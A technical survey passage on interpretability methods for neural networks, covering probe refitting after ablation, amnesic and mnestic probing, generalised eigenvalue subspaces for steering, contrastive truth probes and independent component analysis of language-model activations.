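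### Refitting the probe after ablation

When researchers ablate a probe direction, they often conclude that the network needs the concept if its performance falls and doesn't need it if performance stays the same. Both conclusions assume that the ablation removed the concept. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested this assumption on small networks that had to track a state while reading a sequence.

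The networks performed three tasks. In the parity task, they reported after each symbol whether the number of ones so far was odd. In the permutation task, they tracked the combined effect of successive reorderings of three objects. In the bracket task, they reported how deeply the current bracket was nested. For each task, Jiang trained five architectures, including a transformer and Mamba, which updates a fixed-size memory as it reads. All had four layers and activations with 128 entries.

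After ablating one probe direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the ablated activations. In 58 of 60 runs, its accuracy was within two percentage points of the original probe's. In one transformer, bracket depth was perfectly readable before and after the ablation. Removing all the directions of a multiclass probe didn't prevent recovery either.

Removing one direction reduced accuracy by close to a third in the bracket task. In the other two tasks, the main text reports losses of 0% to 4.9%, although an appendix reports losses of 19% and 32% for two of the parity networks. A loss near zero can't mean that the parity networks don't use parity, because parity is their required output. A large loss does show that later computation responds to the removed direction, but the network may have depended on that direction rather than on the concept, which the new probe could still read.

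Jiang recommends training a new probe before interpreting any ablation, which takes little effort. Testing only the old probe can be misleading. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on four language models of seven to nine billion parameters, which removed the ten directions that separate the average activations for eleven languages. The original probe's accuracy at identifying the language fell from 100% to between 24% and 36% in three of the models, but a new probe was over 99.7% accurate in all four.

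This is consistent with the argument about averages, because Punglia and colleagues computed the averages on one set of maths problems and tested the probes on another. Removing ten directions is enough to erase every difference between the eleven averages on the first set, but the new probe's success shows that the language averages still differed on the test problems.

The old probe's failure also doesn't show that the removed directions were specific to language. Removing ten principal components, chosen without language labels, reduced the probe's accuracy about as much in the same three models. Removing ten random directions had no effect.

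### Amnesic and mnestic probing

Elazar and others introduced amnesic probing in 2021. They remove a concept with INLP, let the network continue from the edited activations, and measure how much its performance falls. They compare this with the fall after removing the same number of random directions. If removing the concept lowers performance more, they conclude that the network used it.

Jiang used this method on the same small networks. In nine of the ten combinations of architecture with the parity or permutation task, removing the INLP subspace reduced accuracy above chance by 78% to 98%. Removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by at most 4%. So amnesic probing gave the right answer on these tasks, where removing one direction had mostly failed.

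The erasure was often incomplete and often affected more than the concept. Jiang stopped after removing 100 of 128 directions, and in 12 of the 15 combinations, including those on brackets, at least one run reached this limit with the concept still readable. Removing 100 random directions reduced performance on the bracket task by 31% to 64%, so a fairer comparison there uses 32 directions. Removing a 32-direction INLP subspace reduced the transformer's performance by 83%, compared with 4% for a random subspace of the same size. The difference was smaller for the two older recurrent architectures.

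In one Mamba run, a new linear probe could no longer read parity after INLP removed 23 directions from the last of the network's four layers, but the network still solved the task perfectly well. Little computation follows that layer, so the probe may have missed something that the output layer could still read. This seems more likely than a hidden nonlinear code.

Amnesic probing can also fail badly on tasks where the right answer is known. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. The second sentence replaces a phrase in the first, and the correct answer depends on two features: how the two phrases are related, and whether the context reverses the direction of the inference. For example, "She owns a poodle" implies "She owns a dog", but "She owns no poodle" doesn't imply "She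 owns no dog".

One version of RoBERTa, a text model, answered 79.8% of these questions correctly. Removing either feature changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, and removing their combination changed it by 0.3. Rozanova and colleagues then used INLP to remove the correct answer itself from the activation that goes into the final classifier. The probe's accuracy fell by 37 points, but the model's fell by only 1.6. Taken literally, this would mean the model barely uses its representation of the answer to produce the answer.

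They think INLP removed too few directions from a highly redundant representation. They discount nonlinear information because the final classifier is linear, but RoBERTa's usual classifier has a nonlinear layer before its output. The model could therefore have used information that the linear probes could not detect.

Random controls do little to resolve this. Removing 10 random directions from an activation with 1,024 entries leaves about 99% of the squared length of any vector, on average. The control will almost always show no damage, so even slight damage from removing the probe directions would exceed it. If neither removal does any damage, the comparison doesn't show whether the network ignores the concept or has another copy. Jiang also tested single random directions along which activations varied about as much as along the probe direction. These are a stronger control, and removing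 one eliminated at most 0.4% of the accuracy above chance.

Rozanova and colleagues propose the reverse edit, which they call mnestic probing. It keeps only the directions that INLP found and removes everything else:

h′ = Ph.

Adding directions in the order INLP had found them raised the models' accuracy steeply for the answer label and for the combination of the two features, and almost as steeply for the relation between the phrases. For the feature that reverses inferences, accuracy rose little faster than with random directions. So in this setting, mnestic probing detected effects that amnesic probing had missed.

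This test needs many random controls because the results vary so much. Keeping just three random directions sometimes matched the full model's accuracy and sometimes fell far below it, so a single random draw could make a useful feature look irrelevant.

### Changing a concept instead of removing it

Researchers can also use an INLP subspace to switch a concept from one value to the other. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) did this for grammar in BERT. In "The skater the officers love is happy", the verb "is" lies outside the clause "the officers love", so it should agree with "skater". If BERT wrongly treated the verb as part of that clause, it should prefer "are".

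They used INLP to find eight directions that distinguish words inside such clauses from words outside them. To make an activation look as if its word were inside, they flipped the sign of its component along every direction whose classifier labeled it as outside, then multiplied all eight components by four. The opposite edit made the word look as if it were outside. Based on grammar, the two edits should shift the preference between "is" and "are" in opposite directions, which is a more specific prediction than a general loss of accuracy.

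Probes could detect the clause boundary in every layer, but the edits changed BERT's choice of verb as expected from the grammar only in the middle layers. Ravfogel and colleagues chose eight directions as a compromise, because fewer could miss part of the concept and more could include unrelated information. At the extreme, running INLP for 768 rounds would return the whole space.

A change in behaviour can still have a different cause from the one researchers proposed. Punglia and colleagues tested whether editing language subspaces improves mathematical reasoning by removing interference from the question's language. In Qwen2.5-7B, the edit that most improved accuracy raised it from 62.8% to 65.8%. But the share of responses in the question's language fell from 99.8% to 80.6%, and the share that were both correct and in that language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%.

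Changing the worked examples in the prompt to English, without editing any activations, also gave slightly higher accuracy and many more answers in the wrong language. The edit may therefore have helped mainly by switching the model to a language in which it is more accurate on these problems. A much smaller edit that removed a single direction raised the share of correct answers in the right language by 1.6 points. Punglia and colleagues chose this edit from 37 using the same problems on which they report the gain, so the gain needs to be confirmed on new problems.

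## What can a generalised eigenvalue subspace find that a probe cannot?

A linear probe trained with a convex loss can't detect a concept that leaves the average activation unchanged. The concept may still change how widely activations spread along some direction, and generalised eigenvalue methods can find that direction by comparing variances.

### A concept that changes only the spread

Suppose activations have two coordinates. Without the concept, both are independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. With the concept, the first coordinate has the same distribution, and the second is +3 or −3 with equal probability, plus noise of variance 1. The second coordinate's mean is still 0, but its variance is 9 + 1 = 10. The strength of an opinion might work like this if emphatic reviews lie near either end of a positive–negative axis and lukewarm ones lie near the middle.

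Every linear score is symmetric around zero in both groups, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. A cut-off at 1.73 on the second coordinate would classify 70% of a balanced set correctly, but logistic regression doesn't find it. The difference between the group means is zero, so it gives no direction to steer along either.

The variance along the second coordinate is 10 times as large with the concept as without it, while the variance along the first is the same either way. Once we know to use the second coordinate, its square identifies the concept with an AUROC of 0.97.

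### The generalised eigenvalue problem

With more coordinates, the direction we want may be a combination of many of them. Let A be the covariance of activations with the concept and B the covariance without it. Scores along a direction w have variance wᵀAw in the first group and wᵀBw in the second, so we look for the w that maximises

wᵀAw / wᵀBw.

Setting the derivative to zero gives Aw(wᵀBw) = Bw(wᵀAw). Dividing by wᵀBw gives

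Aw = cBw,

where c is the ratio itself. This is a generalised eigenvalue problem, and the solution with the largest c is the best direction. The next solution has the largest ratio among directions whose scores are uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The leading k solutions span a subspace of rank k. In the example, A = diag(1, 10) and B is the identity, so the solutions are (0, 1) with c = 10 and (1, 0) with c = 1.

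The Fisher discriminant is the special case where A = mmᵀ, the outer product of the mean difference with itself, and B = S, the within-class covariance. The ratio is then (w·m)²/(wᵀSw), and the equation becomes m(m·w) = cSw. The left side is a multiple of m, so w must be a multiple of S⁻¹m when c is nonzero. Because mmᵀ has rank one, every other eigenvalue is zero, so a two-class discriminant gives only one direction, while other choices of A and B can give more.

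| A | B | Where the ratio is large |
|---|---|---|
| Outer product of the mean difference | Within-class covariance | The classes have different averages |
| Covariance with the concept | Covariance without it | Activations vary more when the concept is present |
| Covariance of differences within matched pairs | Covariance of all activations | The two members of a pair have opposite scores |
| Covariance of all layers together | Covariance within each layer | Different layers carry the same score |

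Conversely, the choice in the second row can miss a concept that a probe reads perfectly. If the concept shifts every activation by m and changes nothing else, A equals B and every ratio is 1. Measuring both groups around a common centre, instead of around their own averages, includes the shift.

### Turning the eigenvector into an edit

The problem depends on w only through the score w·h, so w is a reading direction, like a probe. When we change coordinates, w changes as a probe does, while the ratio c stays the same.

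To see what goes wrong if we steer with it directly, suppose the network mixes the same two quantities like the signal and heartbeat in Haufe and colleagues' example: h = (z + u, u), where z is the coordinate that the concept spreads out and u is the other one. The covariances are now

A = [[11, 1], [1, 1]] and B = [[2, 1], [1, 1]].

The leading eigenvector is w = (1, −1), which recovers z exactly, again with c = 10. As in that example, adding w to an activation would also lower the second coordinate, which the concept doesn't affect.

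Multiplying by the covariance turns this filter into a pattern, and here Bw = (1, 0), which is correct. The covariances with and without the concept give the same direction, because Aw = cBw. To remove the component without disturbing u, we can use LEACE's edit with Bw in place of the mean difference.

Converting the direction doesn't determine which way to push. In the example, adding 3 or −3 along the second coordinate moves an activation into one of the two clusters that the concept produces. If the output is the coordinate's square, either push raises the average output from 1 to 10 for examples without the concept. The gradient is twice the coordinate and averages to zero over these examples, so an average sensitivity direction would miss this effect, as a probe does.

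### Few examples and the choice of rank

The largest ratio in a sample is misleading when examples are few, because the method searches every direction for the most extreme one. If activations have 100 independent Gaussian coordinates and the concept changes nothing, random-matrix theory predicts a largest sample ratio of about 14 with 200 examples in each group. That is higher than the true ratio of 10 in the example. With 1,000 per group, it is still about 2.5. If B is estimated from fewer than 100 examples, it has zero variance along some directions, and the ratio there is infinite.

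Replacing B with B + λI limits this. If a third coordinate's variance rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 with the concept, its ratio is 100, compared with 10 for the second coordinate. With λ = 0.01, the ratios fall to about 1 and 9.9. As in ridge regression, the penalty suppresses low-variance directions whether they are spurious or real. Its size also has to suit the scale of the activations, so some methods instead mix B with a multiple of the identity that has the same average variance.

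A permutation test can then show how many directions to keep. The test centres each group on its own average, shuffles the labels, and solves the problem again with the same penalty. It repeats the shuffle several hundred times and keeps the leading directions whose eigenvalues exceed the 95th percentile of their shuffled counterparts. Examples that share a question or template should stay together in each shuffle, or the test will treat them as more independent than they are.

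### Truth probes without labels

Comparing the variance of true and false statements can miss a direction that matters for truth. In the model of Bürger and colleagues, for example, true and false statements in a balanced set have the same variance along the polarity-dependent direction. Matching each statement with a counterpart avoids this problem.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) uses such pairs to rework contrast-consistent search, an unsupervised method that Burns and others introduced in 2023. The original method trains a probe with two loss terms. One encourages the probabilities for a statement and its negation to add up to one, and the other favours probabilities close to zero or one. Researchers know that one member of each pair is true and the other false, but they don't label which one is true.

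When Schouten and Bloem dropped the second term, average accuracy on five datasets fell from between 87% and 100% to between 60% and 70%. Holding the probe's length fixed didn't restore the accuracy. Along a direction in which activations hardly vary, both probabilities are close to one half and add up to one whatever the statements mean. The second term pushes the probe away from these low-variance directions, but it also favours high-variance directions that may have nothing to do with truth.

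They therefore measure consistency relative to overall variance. Let a and b be the scores of the two members of a pair, after centring. The ratio

Σ(a − b)² / Σ(a² + b²)

is 2 if the scores are always exact opposites, 1 if they are uncorrelated, and 0 if they are always equal. Maximising it is a generalised eigenvalue problem. Schouten and Bloem also tried subtracting the two variances instead of dividing them, which needs only an ordinary eigendecomposition.

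They tested both versions at layer 16 of Llama-2-7B. The table shows percent accuracy on some of the datasets and, for contrast-consistent search, gives the range over 30 random starts. The last column uses the principal component along which the pair differences vary most, without correcting for overall variance.

| Dataset and token | Contrast-consistent search | Subtracting | Dividing | Top component |
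|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, full stop | 98–99 | 99 | 99 | 51 |
| Amazon reviews, full stop | 92–93 | 93 | 93 | 53 |
| Sentence inference (SNLI), answer | 49–90 | 82 | 73 | 77 |
| Plausible causes (COPA), answer | 51–68 | 53 | 52 | 54 |

The eigenproblems match contrast-consistent search where that method is reliable, and they don't depend on a random start. On the cities data, correcting for overall variance raises accuracy from chance to near-perfect. On SNLI, the eigenproblems did worse, with or without the correction, than the median random start of contrast-consistent search, which reached 86%.

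COPA shows why it helps to have more than one direction. Each item describes an event and offers two possible causes or effects. The leading eigenvector predicts the right answer no better than chance. Schouten and Bloem looked at the items with the most extreme scores and found that it separates pleasant answers from unpleasant ones, such as guests being gracious from guests going hungry. The second eigenvector predicts the right answer with 70% accuracy. The second principal component of the pair differences reaches 71%, so this result doesn't depend on the eigenproblem. Schouten and Bloem also needed labels to find out which direction represents truth.

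Schouten and Bloem also wrote four versions of each city statement, affirmative or negated and with the right or wrong country, and used the differences between all of them. On new statements, the first eigenvector separated true from false, the second separated right countries from wrong ones regardless of negation, and the third separated affirmative from negated. They conclude that three orthogonal directions together encode truth and polarity. The evidence for this is that each eigenvector matched one distinction, since the method could have returned three mixtures of them instead. The number of directions and their orthogonality are not evidence, because the averages of four versions can differ along at most three independent directions, and the version of the method with subtraction always produces perpendicular eigenvectors.

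Schouten and Bloem distinguish the direction that best separates the two members of a pair from the direction that leads from one member to the other. They report that their method can't tell these apart, because both problems have the same eigenvectors. For the version with division, the conversion described above can distinguish the two directions. Suppose the members of every pair differ only along a direction t, and let G be the covariance of all the activations. The left side of the eigenvalue equation is then a multiple of t, so Gw is also a multiple of t. The eigenvector w is therefore the classifier, and Gw is the translation from one member towards the other. Schouten and Bloem tested only classification, so it is not yet known whether Gw steers a real model well.

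### Steering with the eigenvector, or with a filtered mean

In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) steered with the eigenvector itself to try to suppress traits such as sycophancy, hallucination and apathy in Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models. For each trait, A was the covariance of activations under instructions to show that trait, and B was 0.01 times the identity plus the covariance under instructions to show the other traits. They scaled the eigenvector to the length of the mean difference and chose its sign to agree with the mean difference. The score was the drop in the trait multiplied by the coherence of the answers.

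The eigenvector beat the mean difference in only one of 14 settings. In that setting, the score rose only from −20.0 to −17.7, and a negative score means steering strengthened the trait it was supposed to suppress. A regularised Fisher discriminant beat the mean difference in two of 21 settings, which fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that directions good for reading a concept tend to steer poorly.

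One reason to expect this result is that Razdan and Balamurugan added w without converting it into a displacement. Another is that their covariances describe how answers vary while the model shows the trait, and this variation may have little to do with how strong the trait is. For example, two sycophantic answers can differ far more in topic or length than in sycophancy.

The samples were also small. Each trait had 100 activations, so six other traits would supply at most 600, in models whose activations have 1,536 to 4,096 entries. Along most directions, the denominator was therefore just the penalty of 0.01. The strength of that penalty relative to the variance differed between models. At a somewhat earlier layer, the largest variance along any direction was below 1 in Llama and between about 8 and 82 in the smaller Qwen model. The result is good evidence against adding an unconverted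 eigenvector from a few hundred examples, but weaker evidence about other uses of the same subspace.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, use eigenvectors to clean up a displacement instead of replacing it. They start from δ, the average activation for the target concept minus the average over all concepts in the dataset. They then compute

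A − rB,

where A is the spread of the target's activations around the overall average, B is the mean spread for the other concepts, and r is a weight. The leading k eigenvectors of this matrix span a subspace, and the steering vector is the part of δ inside it.

Subtracting r times the other concepts' variance from the target's variance favours directions with large variances. Suppose the target has variance 1,000 and the other concepts 900 along one direction, and 10 and 1 along another. With r = 1, the first direction scores 100 and the second scores 9, although the ratio of target variance to other variance is about 1.1 for the first and 10 for the second. With r = 2, the scores are −800 and 8. A direction scores above zero only if its ratio exceeds r, so raising r brings the method closer to the generalised eigenvalue problem. When r equals the largest ratio, the leading generalised eigenvector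 has the highest score, which is zero.

Xenos and colleagues tested the filtered vector in three models of eight to nine billion parameters, on personality traits, emotions, truthfulness and the assorted concepts in the steering benchmark AxBench. It beat six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and concept set. AxBench scores answers from 0 to 2 on how well they express the concept, follow the instruction and read fluently. In Gemma-2-9B, the mean difference scored 0.48 and the filtered vector scored 0.84, but asking for the concept in the prompt scored higher, at 1.03. Twenty-three human raters ranked the five methods they compared in the same order as the automated judge.

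The method has two more settings to tune than the mean difference, k and r, and Xenos and colleagues tuned them for each concept. With the same values everywhere, it still came first among the steering methods in 10 of the 12 combinations, and scored 0.70 on AxBench in Gemma. Measuring δ from the average of all concepts also helped. Filtering added 0.28 to 0.36 points to an ordinary mean difference, but only 0.17 to 0.19 once δ was measured this way.

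In another experiment, they drew about 90% of the examples from one topic. The unfiltered δ then had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The filtered vector had a cosine of 0.07 and scored 0.543, close to the 0.583 from deleting the topic direction. The filter had no topic labels, but it can remove the topic direction because the other concepts' examples also vary by topic, which makes the variance along that direction large in B. If only the target's examples varied in some way unrelated to the concept, the filter would tend to keep the direction of that variation.

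*PRISM-Δ* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar subtraction inside attention heads to make a model give more weight to a highlighted part of its prompt. It decomposes the difference between two cross-covariance matrices, one from relevant questions and one from irrelevant ones, so that any direction common to both cancels. The resulting edits matched or beat the best existing method in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

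### A large ratio without an effect

Suppose that later layers in the two-coordinate example respond only to the first coordinate. The second still has a variance ratio of 10, but removing it doesn't change the output. A and B come from stored activations, so no choice of them can rule out that a direction with a high variance ratio has no effect on the output.

The choice of texts can also produce a large ratio. If the examples with the concept cover ten topics and the examples without it cover one, the leading eigenvectors will mostly describe topics. Later layers may well use topic, so an edit in this subspace could have a large effect without changing the concept. Evidence that later layers use the concept therefore requires an edit, a measure of the output that is specific to the concept, and a comparison with edits that should not affect that measure.

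### A subspace shared across layers

In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made such edits in a subspace they found without using labels or outputs. They gave Llama-3.1-70B examples of descriptions paired with words, such as "dried grape" and "raisin", followed by a new description to name. The descriptions covered 1,854 object concepts. They recorded the activation at the last token, from which the model predicts the word.

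Their method, generalised canonical correlation analysis, looks for scores that many layers carry in common. For each layer X, with one row per concept, the matrix

P = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ

takes any list of scores, one per concept, and returns the closest match that a linear readout of that layer can produce, apart from the small penalty λ. Xu and colleagues added up these matrices over layers 38 to 79 and took the leading eigenvectors, which are the lists of scores that the layers jointly reproduce best. To choose the rank, they shuffled the order of the concepts separately in each layer 500 times, which destroys the match between layers but not the variance within them. About 1,180 of 8,192 dimensions passed.

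They then tested this subspace in three ways, with 24 worked examples in the prompt:

- They corrupted part of the prompt and restored only the subspace component from the intact run. Around layer 40, this recovered 91% of the lost log-probability of the right word when the example descriptions were wrong, and 88% when the example words were wrong. When the new description was wrong, it recovered 98% around layer 42.
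- They removed the subspace component. The log-probability of the right word fell by more than 1 at the worst layers, which means the probability fell to less than 37% of its former value.
- They kept the subspace component and removed everything else. Performance stayed close to normal at most layers and dropped only near the end.

Random subspaces of the same rank had much smaller effects. So the model can function using almost only this subspace, but it can also function partly without it. Xu and colleagues suggest that redundancy or other pathways explain why. Attention is one such pathway, because layers after the edit can retrieve information again from earlier tokens.

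The random baseline is easy to beat. A random subspace with 1,180 of 8,192 dimensions keeps 14% of an activation's squared length on average. The shared subspace is computed from the activations themselves, which can span at most 1,853 dimensions around their average because there are only 1,854 concepts, so it covers a large part of the variation in the sample. The leading 1,180 principal components of a single layer would be a stricter control. They would show whether the result depends on the layers sharing these directions or only on activations varying a lot along them.

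The same arithmetic applies to the comparison between models. In Qwen2.5-3B, random subspaces often did as well as the shared one or better, and Xu and colleagues infer that smaller models rely less on a well-defined conceptual subspace. But the permutation test there selected 1,537 of 2,048 dimensions, so a random subspace of that size keeps about 75% of an activation's squared length. Restoring that much should repair much of the damage whatever the model's size.

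The permutation test also didn't find the point where useful information ends. Xu and colleagues repeated the edits in Llama with ranks from 64 to 2,048, and the effects of restoring and removing the subspace kept growing past rank 1,180. The extra directions were less consistent across layers and prompts, but the model still used them.

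## What can independent component analysis find that a probe cannot?

Independent component analysis (ICA) can find concepts without labels, which a probe requires. ICA assumes that each activation is a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by a quantity that varies independently of the others, and it estimates both the directions and the quantities. When the assumption holds, ICA gives one direction for reading each quantity and another for editing it.

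### Centre, whiten, rotate

Suppose two independent quantities, called sources, produce an activation with two coordinates:

h = s₁(2, 1) + s₂(1, 2).

Each source is 0 with probability 8/9, 3 with probability 1/18, and −3 with probability 1/18, so it has mean 0 and variance 1. The coordinates of h are 2s₁ + s₂ and s₁ + 2s₂, which have a correlation of 0.8 because each depends on both sources.

Principal components are always perpendicular, and here they lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1). The activation's scores along them are proportional to s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂, so each score mixes the two sources equally. The true directions, (2, 1) and (1, 2), are only 37 degrees apart, so no pair of perpendicular directions could match both.

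ICA has three steps:

1. Centre the activations by subtracting their average.
2. Whiten them, which means rescaling them to have a variance of 1 in every direction. In the example, this gives the coordinates (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2.
3. Rotate the whitened coordinates until they are as non-Gaussian as possible.

The third step works because a sum of independent quantities is usually closer to a Gaussian than the quantities themselves. One measure of the difference is excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of a centred score divided by its squared variance, minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian and positive for a score that is usually near zero but occasionally very large. Each source in the example has an excess kurtosis of 6. A mixture s₁cos θ + s₂sin θ has

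6(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ),

which is 3 for the whitened coordinates, where θ is 45 degrees. It reaches 6 only when the mixture contains a single source, so a further rotation of 45 degrees recovers s₁ and s₂.

### When is the answer unique?

Whitening alone can't identify the independent components, because whitened coordinates keep a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0 under any rotation. Covariance therefore can't determine which rotation is right.

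Non-Gaussianity determines the rotation if the mixing is linear and invertible, the sources are independent, and at most one of them is Gaussian. A standard theorem shows that, under these conditions and with unlimited data, ICA recovers every source up to order, sign and scale.

*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives an example that helps explain the limit on Gaussian sources. If independent Gaussian concepts with variance 1 pass through a mixing matrix G, the activations are Gaussian with covariance GGᵀ. Replacing G with GR, where R is any rotation, leaves GGᵀ unchanged, so both matrices give the activations the same distribution but correspond to different concepts. A single Gaussian source avoids this problem because there is no other Gaussian source to mix it with.

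### Reading with a row, editing with a column

Let A be the matrix whose columns are (2, 1) and (1, 2). The sources are then A⁻¹h, and the first row of A⁻¹ is (2, −1)/3. This unmixing row reads s₁ exactly:

(2(2s₁ + s₂) − (s₁ + 2s₂))/3 = s₁.

To raise s₁ by one without changing s₂, we add the mixing column (2, 1). Adding (2, −1), which lies along the unmixing row for s₁, would instead raise s₁ by 5/3 and lower s₂ by 4/3. Haufe and colleagues call such a row a filter and the corresponding column its pattern.

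Given enough data, a least-squares probe trained to predict s₁ would find the same row. ICA finds both that row and the row for s₂ without labels.

ICA can also separate concepts that a labelled dataset confounds. Suppose the true statements average 2 units higher on s₁ than the false ones and 1 unit higher on s₂. The mean difference is then 2(2, 1) + (1, 2) = (5, 4), and steering with it changes both sources. If we fit ICA on other text in which the sources are independent, its unmixing rows split (5, 4) back into 2 and 1, and we can steer with the first column alone. The split doesn't show which source is truth, though. Combining both columns in these proportions gives the mean difference again, so ICA helps only if we have a reason to leave one out.

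### Fitting ICA to a language model

Barez and colleagues report that early studies of neural-network activations found ICA no more interpretable than sparse autoencoders. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, argue that poor implementations partly explain this finding. They collected a million activations at each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, and fitted ICA to each layer separately.

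The standard algorithm, FastICA, adjusts the rotation repeatedly and accepts the result only when every component has stopped changing. On raw activations, this happened in just 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers. Liu and Han made three changes:

- They divided each activation by its length, so that a few very long activations couldn't dominate the fit. This raised the number of accepted layers to 8.
- They also accepted a layer if about 95% of its components had settled, and flagged the rest as unstable. This raised the number to 10. Together, the two changes cut the total number of iterations from 3,492 to 2,741.
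- If a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again.

Liu and Han then compared the excess kurtosis of scores along three kinds of direction. Scores along random directions were close to Gaussian, scores along public sparse autoencoders' directions were less so, and scores along ICA's unmixing rows were the least Gaussian in all three models. Among the 50 GPT-2 components they sampled for inspection, excess kurtosis ranged from −1.1 to 298, with a median of about 24.

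ICA looks for non-Gaussian scores, so its lead confirms that the fit worked but is weaker evidence that it finds better directions. For the autoencoders, Liu and Han projected activations onto decoder directions, which are displacements like ICA's mixing columns. In the two-source example, projecting onto the correct mixing column (2, 1) gives 5s₁ + 4s₂, with an excess kurtosis of about 3.1, while the unmixing row gives 6. An autoencoder that had found the right directions could therefore still score lower than ICA in this comparison. The autoencoder directions were also less Gaussian than random ones, which is more informative because autoencoder training doesn't directly reward non-Gaussian scores.

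### Matching components to a concept

ICA returns a numbered list of components, so researchers have to work out what each one represents. Liu and Han looked at the texts on which a component scored highest, proposed a label, and tested it on new sentences. One GPT-2 component scored −22.4 at the word "after" in "I went outside to play after I finished my homework." When they replaced "after" with "when", the score there was −1.0. The sign of a component is arbitrary, and its positive and negative sides can need different labels.

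They sampled 50 components from each of the three models and found a label for 142 of the 150, with high confidence for 127. A second annotator checked those 127 and found full support for 121 and partial support for the other 6. The audit did not compare ICA components with random directions or autoencoder features, so it shows that people can label ICA components but not that ICA makes labelling easier.

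Many of the labels describe individual words. Components with higher kurtosis also tended to need fewer preceding words to become active, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. A concept such as truth, which depends on a whole statement, may therefore be harder to find among the most non-Gaussian components.

With labelled examples, researchers can choose the component whose score correlates best with the concept. But among thousands of components, some will correlate with it by chance. With 200 examples and 2,304 unrelated components, the best match would typically have a correlation of about 0.26, so researchers should choose the component using some examples and test it on others.

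A single component may not be enough to capture a concept. Liu and Han traced the word "bank" through a paragraph that used it for both a financial institution and a river's edge, and found no single component that separated the two meanings. Where "bank" meant a river's edge, the strongest components included ones for water, places, sitting and body movement. At the last occurrence, "then a bank of earth", financial components were still active because the model had processed "then a bank" but not yet "of earth". Editing the meaning of "bank" would require deciding which columns belong to the concept and combining them.

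### Probing and perturbation tests

Liu and Han also ran two tests from SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. The sparse-probing test ranks components by how far their average scores differ between two classes of text, then trains a probe on only the top few. Across eight datasets and two layers per model, ICA was competitive with the public autoencoders and consistently better than principal components. In Gemma, it also beat autoencoders with smaller dictionaries. ICA's advantage over principal components suggests that non-Gaussianity is a better guide to concepts than variance, but the test only measures how well a probe can read concepts from the components.

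The perturbation test trains a probe for each class, such as each category of news article. It removes the components most associated with one class and measures how much that class's probe changes compared with the others. Ideally, the intended probe changes a lot and the others change little. ICA did better than the autoencoders when the test removed a small or medium number of components. When it removed many, the autoencoders matched ICA and sometimes did better.

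This is limited evidence about control. The test fixes the number of components removed but not the size of the edit, so ICA's stronger effect could partly reflect larger edits. It also measures the effect on probes, not on the text the model writes. Liu and Han warn against interpreting the test in isolation because its results can depend on the benchmark's settings.

A component's independence also does not show that the network uses it, because ICA, like the variance-ratio methods, analyzes only stored activations. Liu and Han leave steering to future work.

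ICA and autoencoders seem to find partly different directions. For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the autoencoder direction with the largest absolute cosine. Among the sampled components, the median was between 0.42 and 0.44 in each model. In Gemma, the best match among 16,000 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.09, so the median is far above chance, but the weakest matches, at 0.08 to 0.10, are about what chance would produce. *ICA Lens* used different tests from earlier studies, so better software may not explain all of ICA's improved results.

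### Correlated concepts

Whitening forces ICA's components to be uncorrelated in the data used for fitting, but concepts in text often correlate. If s₁ and s₂ had a correlation of 0.5, no pair of components could match both exactly. If both components fit equally well, each could have a correlation of at most 0.97 with its own source. Even with this high correlation, adding one component's mixing column would move the other source 27% as far as the intended one.

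In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap between matching and steering in sparse autoencoders. They didn't test ICA, but the same matching step applies to it. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, varied how strongly two of these concepts correlated in the training data, and trained autoencoders and probes on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

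Most autoencoder features were informative about only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. A probe's accuracy generally kept improving until it used about ten features. Supervised probes identified the concepts better than the autoencoders did until the correlation between concepts reached about 0.9.

For each value of a concept, such as positive sentiment, Mueller and colleagues then set the best-correlated feature to five times its highest activation and used probes at the model's final layer to measure the change in every concept. The intended change usually occurred, but so did many others. To compare them, the researchers divided the intended change by the sum of the changes in all values of the other three concepts. The average ratio was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model, the type of autoencoder and the correlation in the training data. That sum has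 seven to nine terms, so a typical unrelated value moved very roughly an eighth to a half as much as the intended one.

Interactions between features don't explain these side effects. When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects. So a feature can detect one concept well and not interact with other features, yet still change several concepts when steered. The edits were large, and smaller ones might be more selective.

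ICA also needs at least as many dimensions as sources. If three independent sources are mixed into two coordinates, no linear readout can recover all three. In Gemma 2 2B, ICA can return at most 2,304 components, while the public autoencoder Liu and Han compared it with has about 16,000 features. Extensions of ICA allow more sources than dimensions, but Liu and Han didn't test them.

### Concept Component Analysis

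Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, propose a method that doesn't require concepts to be independent. They model text as the product of hidden concepts, such as tense or topic, which can depend on one another in any way. They prove that under certain conditions, the activation that feeds into a language model's output is approximately

A × (log-probabilities of the concepts) + b.

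Here A is a mixing matrix, b is a constant vector, and each log-probability is the log of the probability that a concept takes a certain value, given the text so far. The main condition is that the text almost completely determines the concepts. The text "then a bank" doesn't meet this condition because it leaves a concept open.

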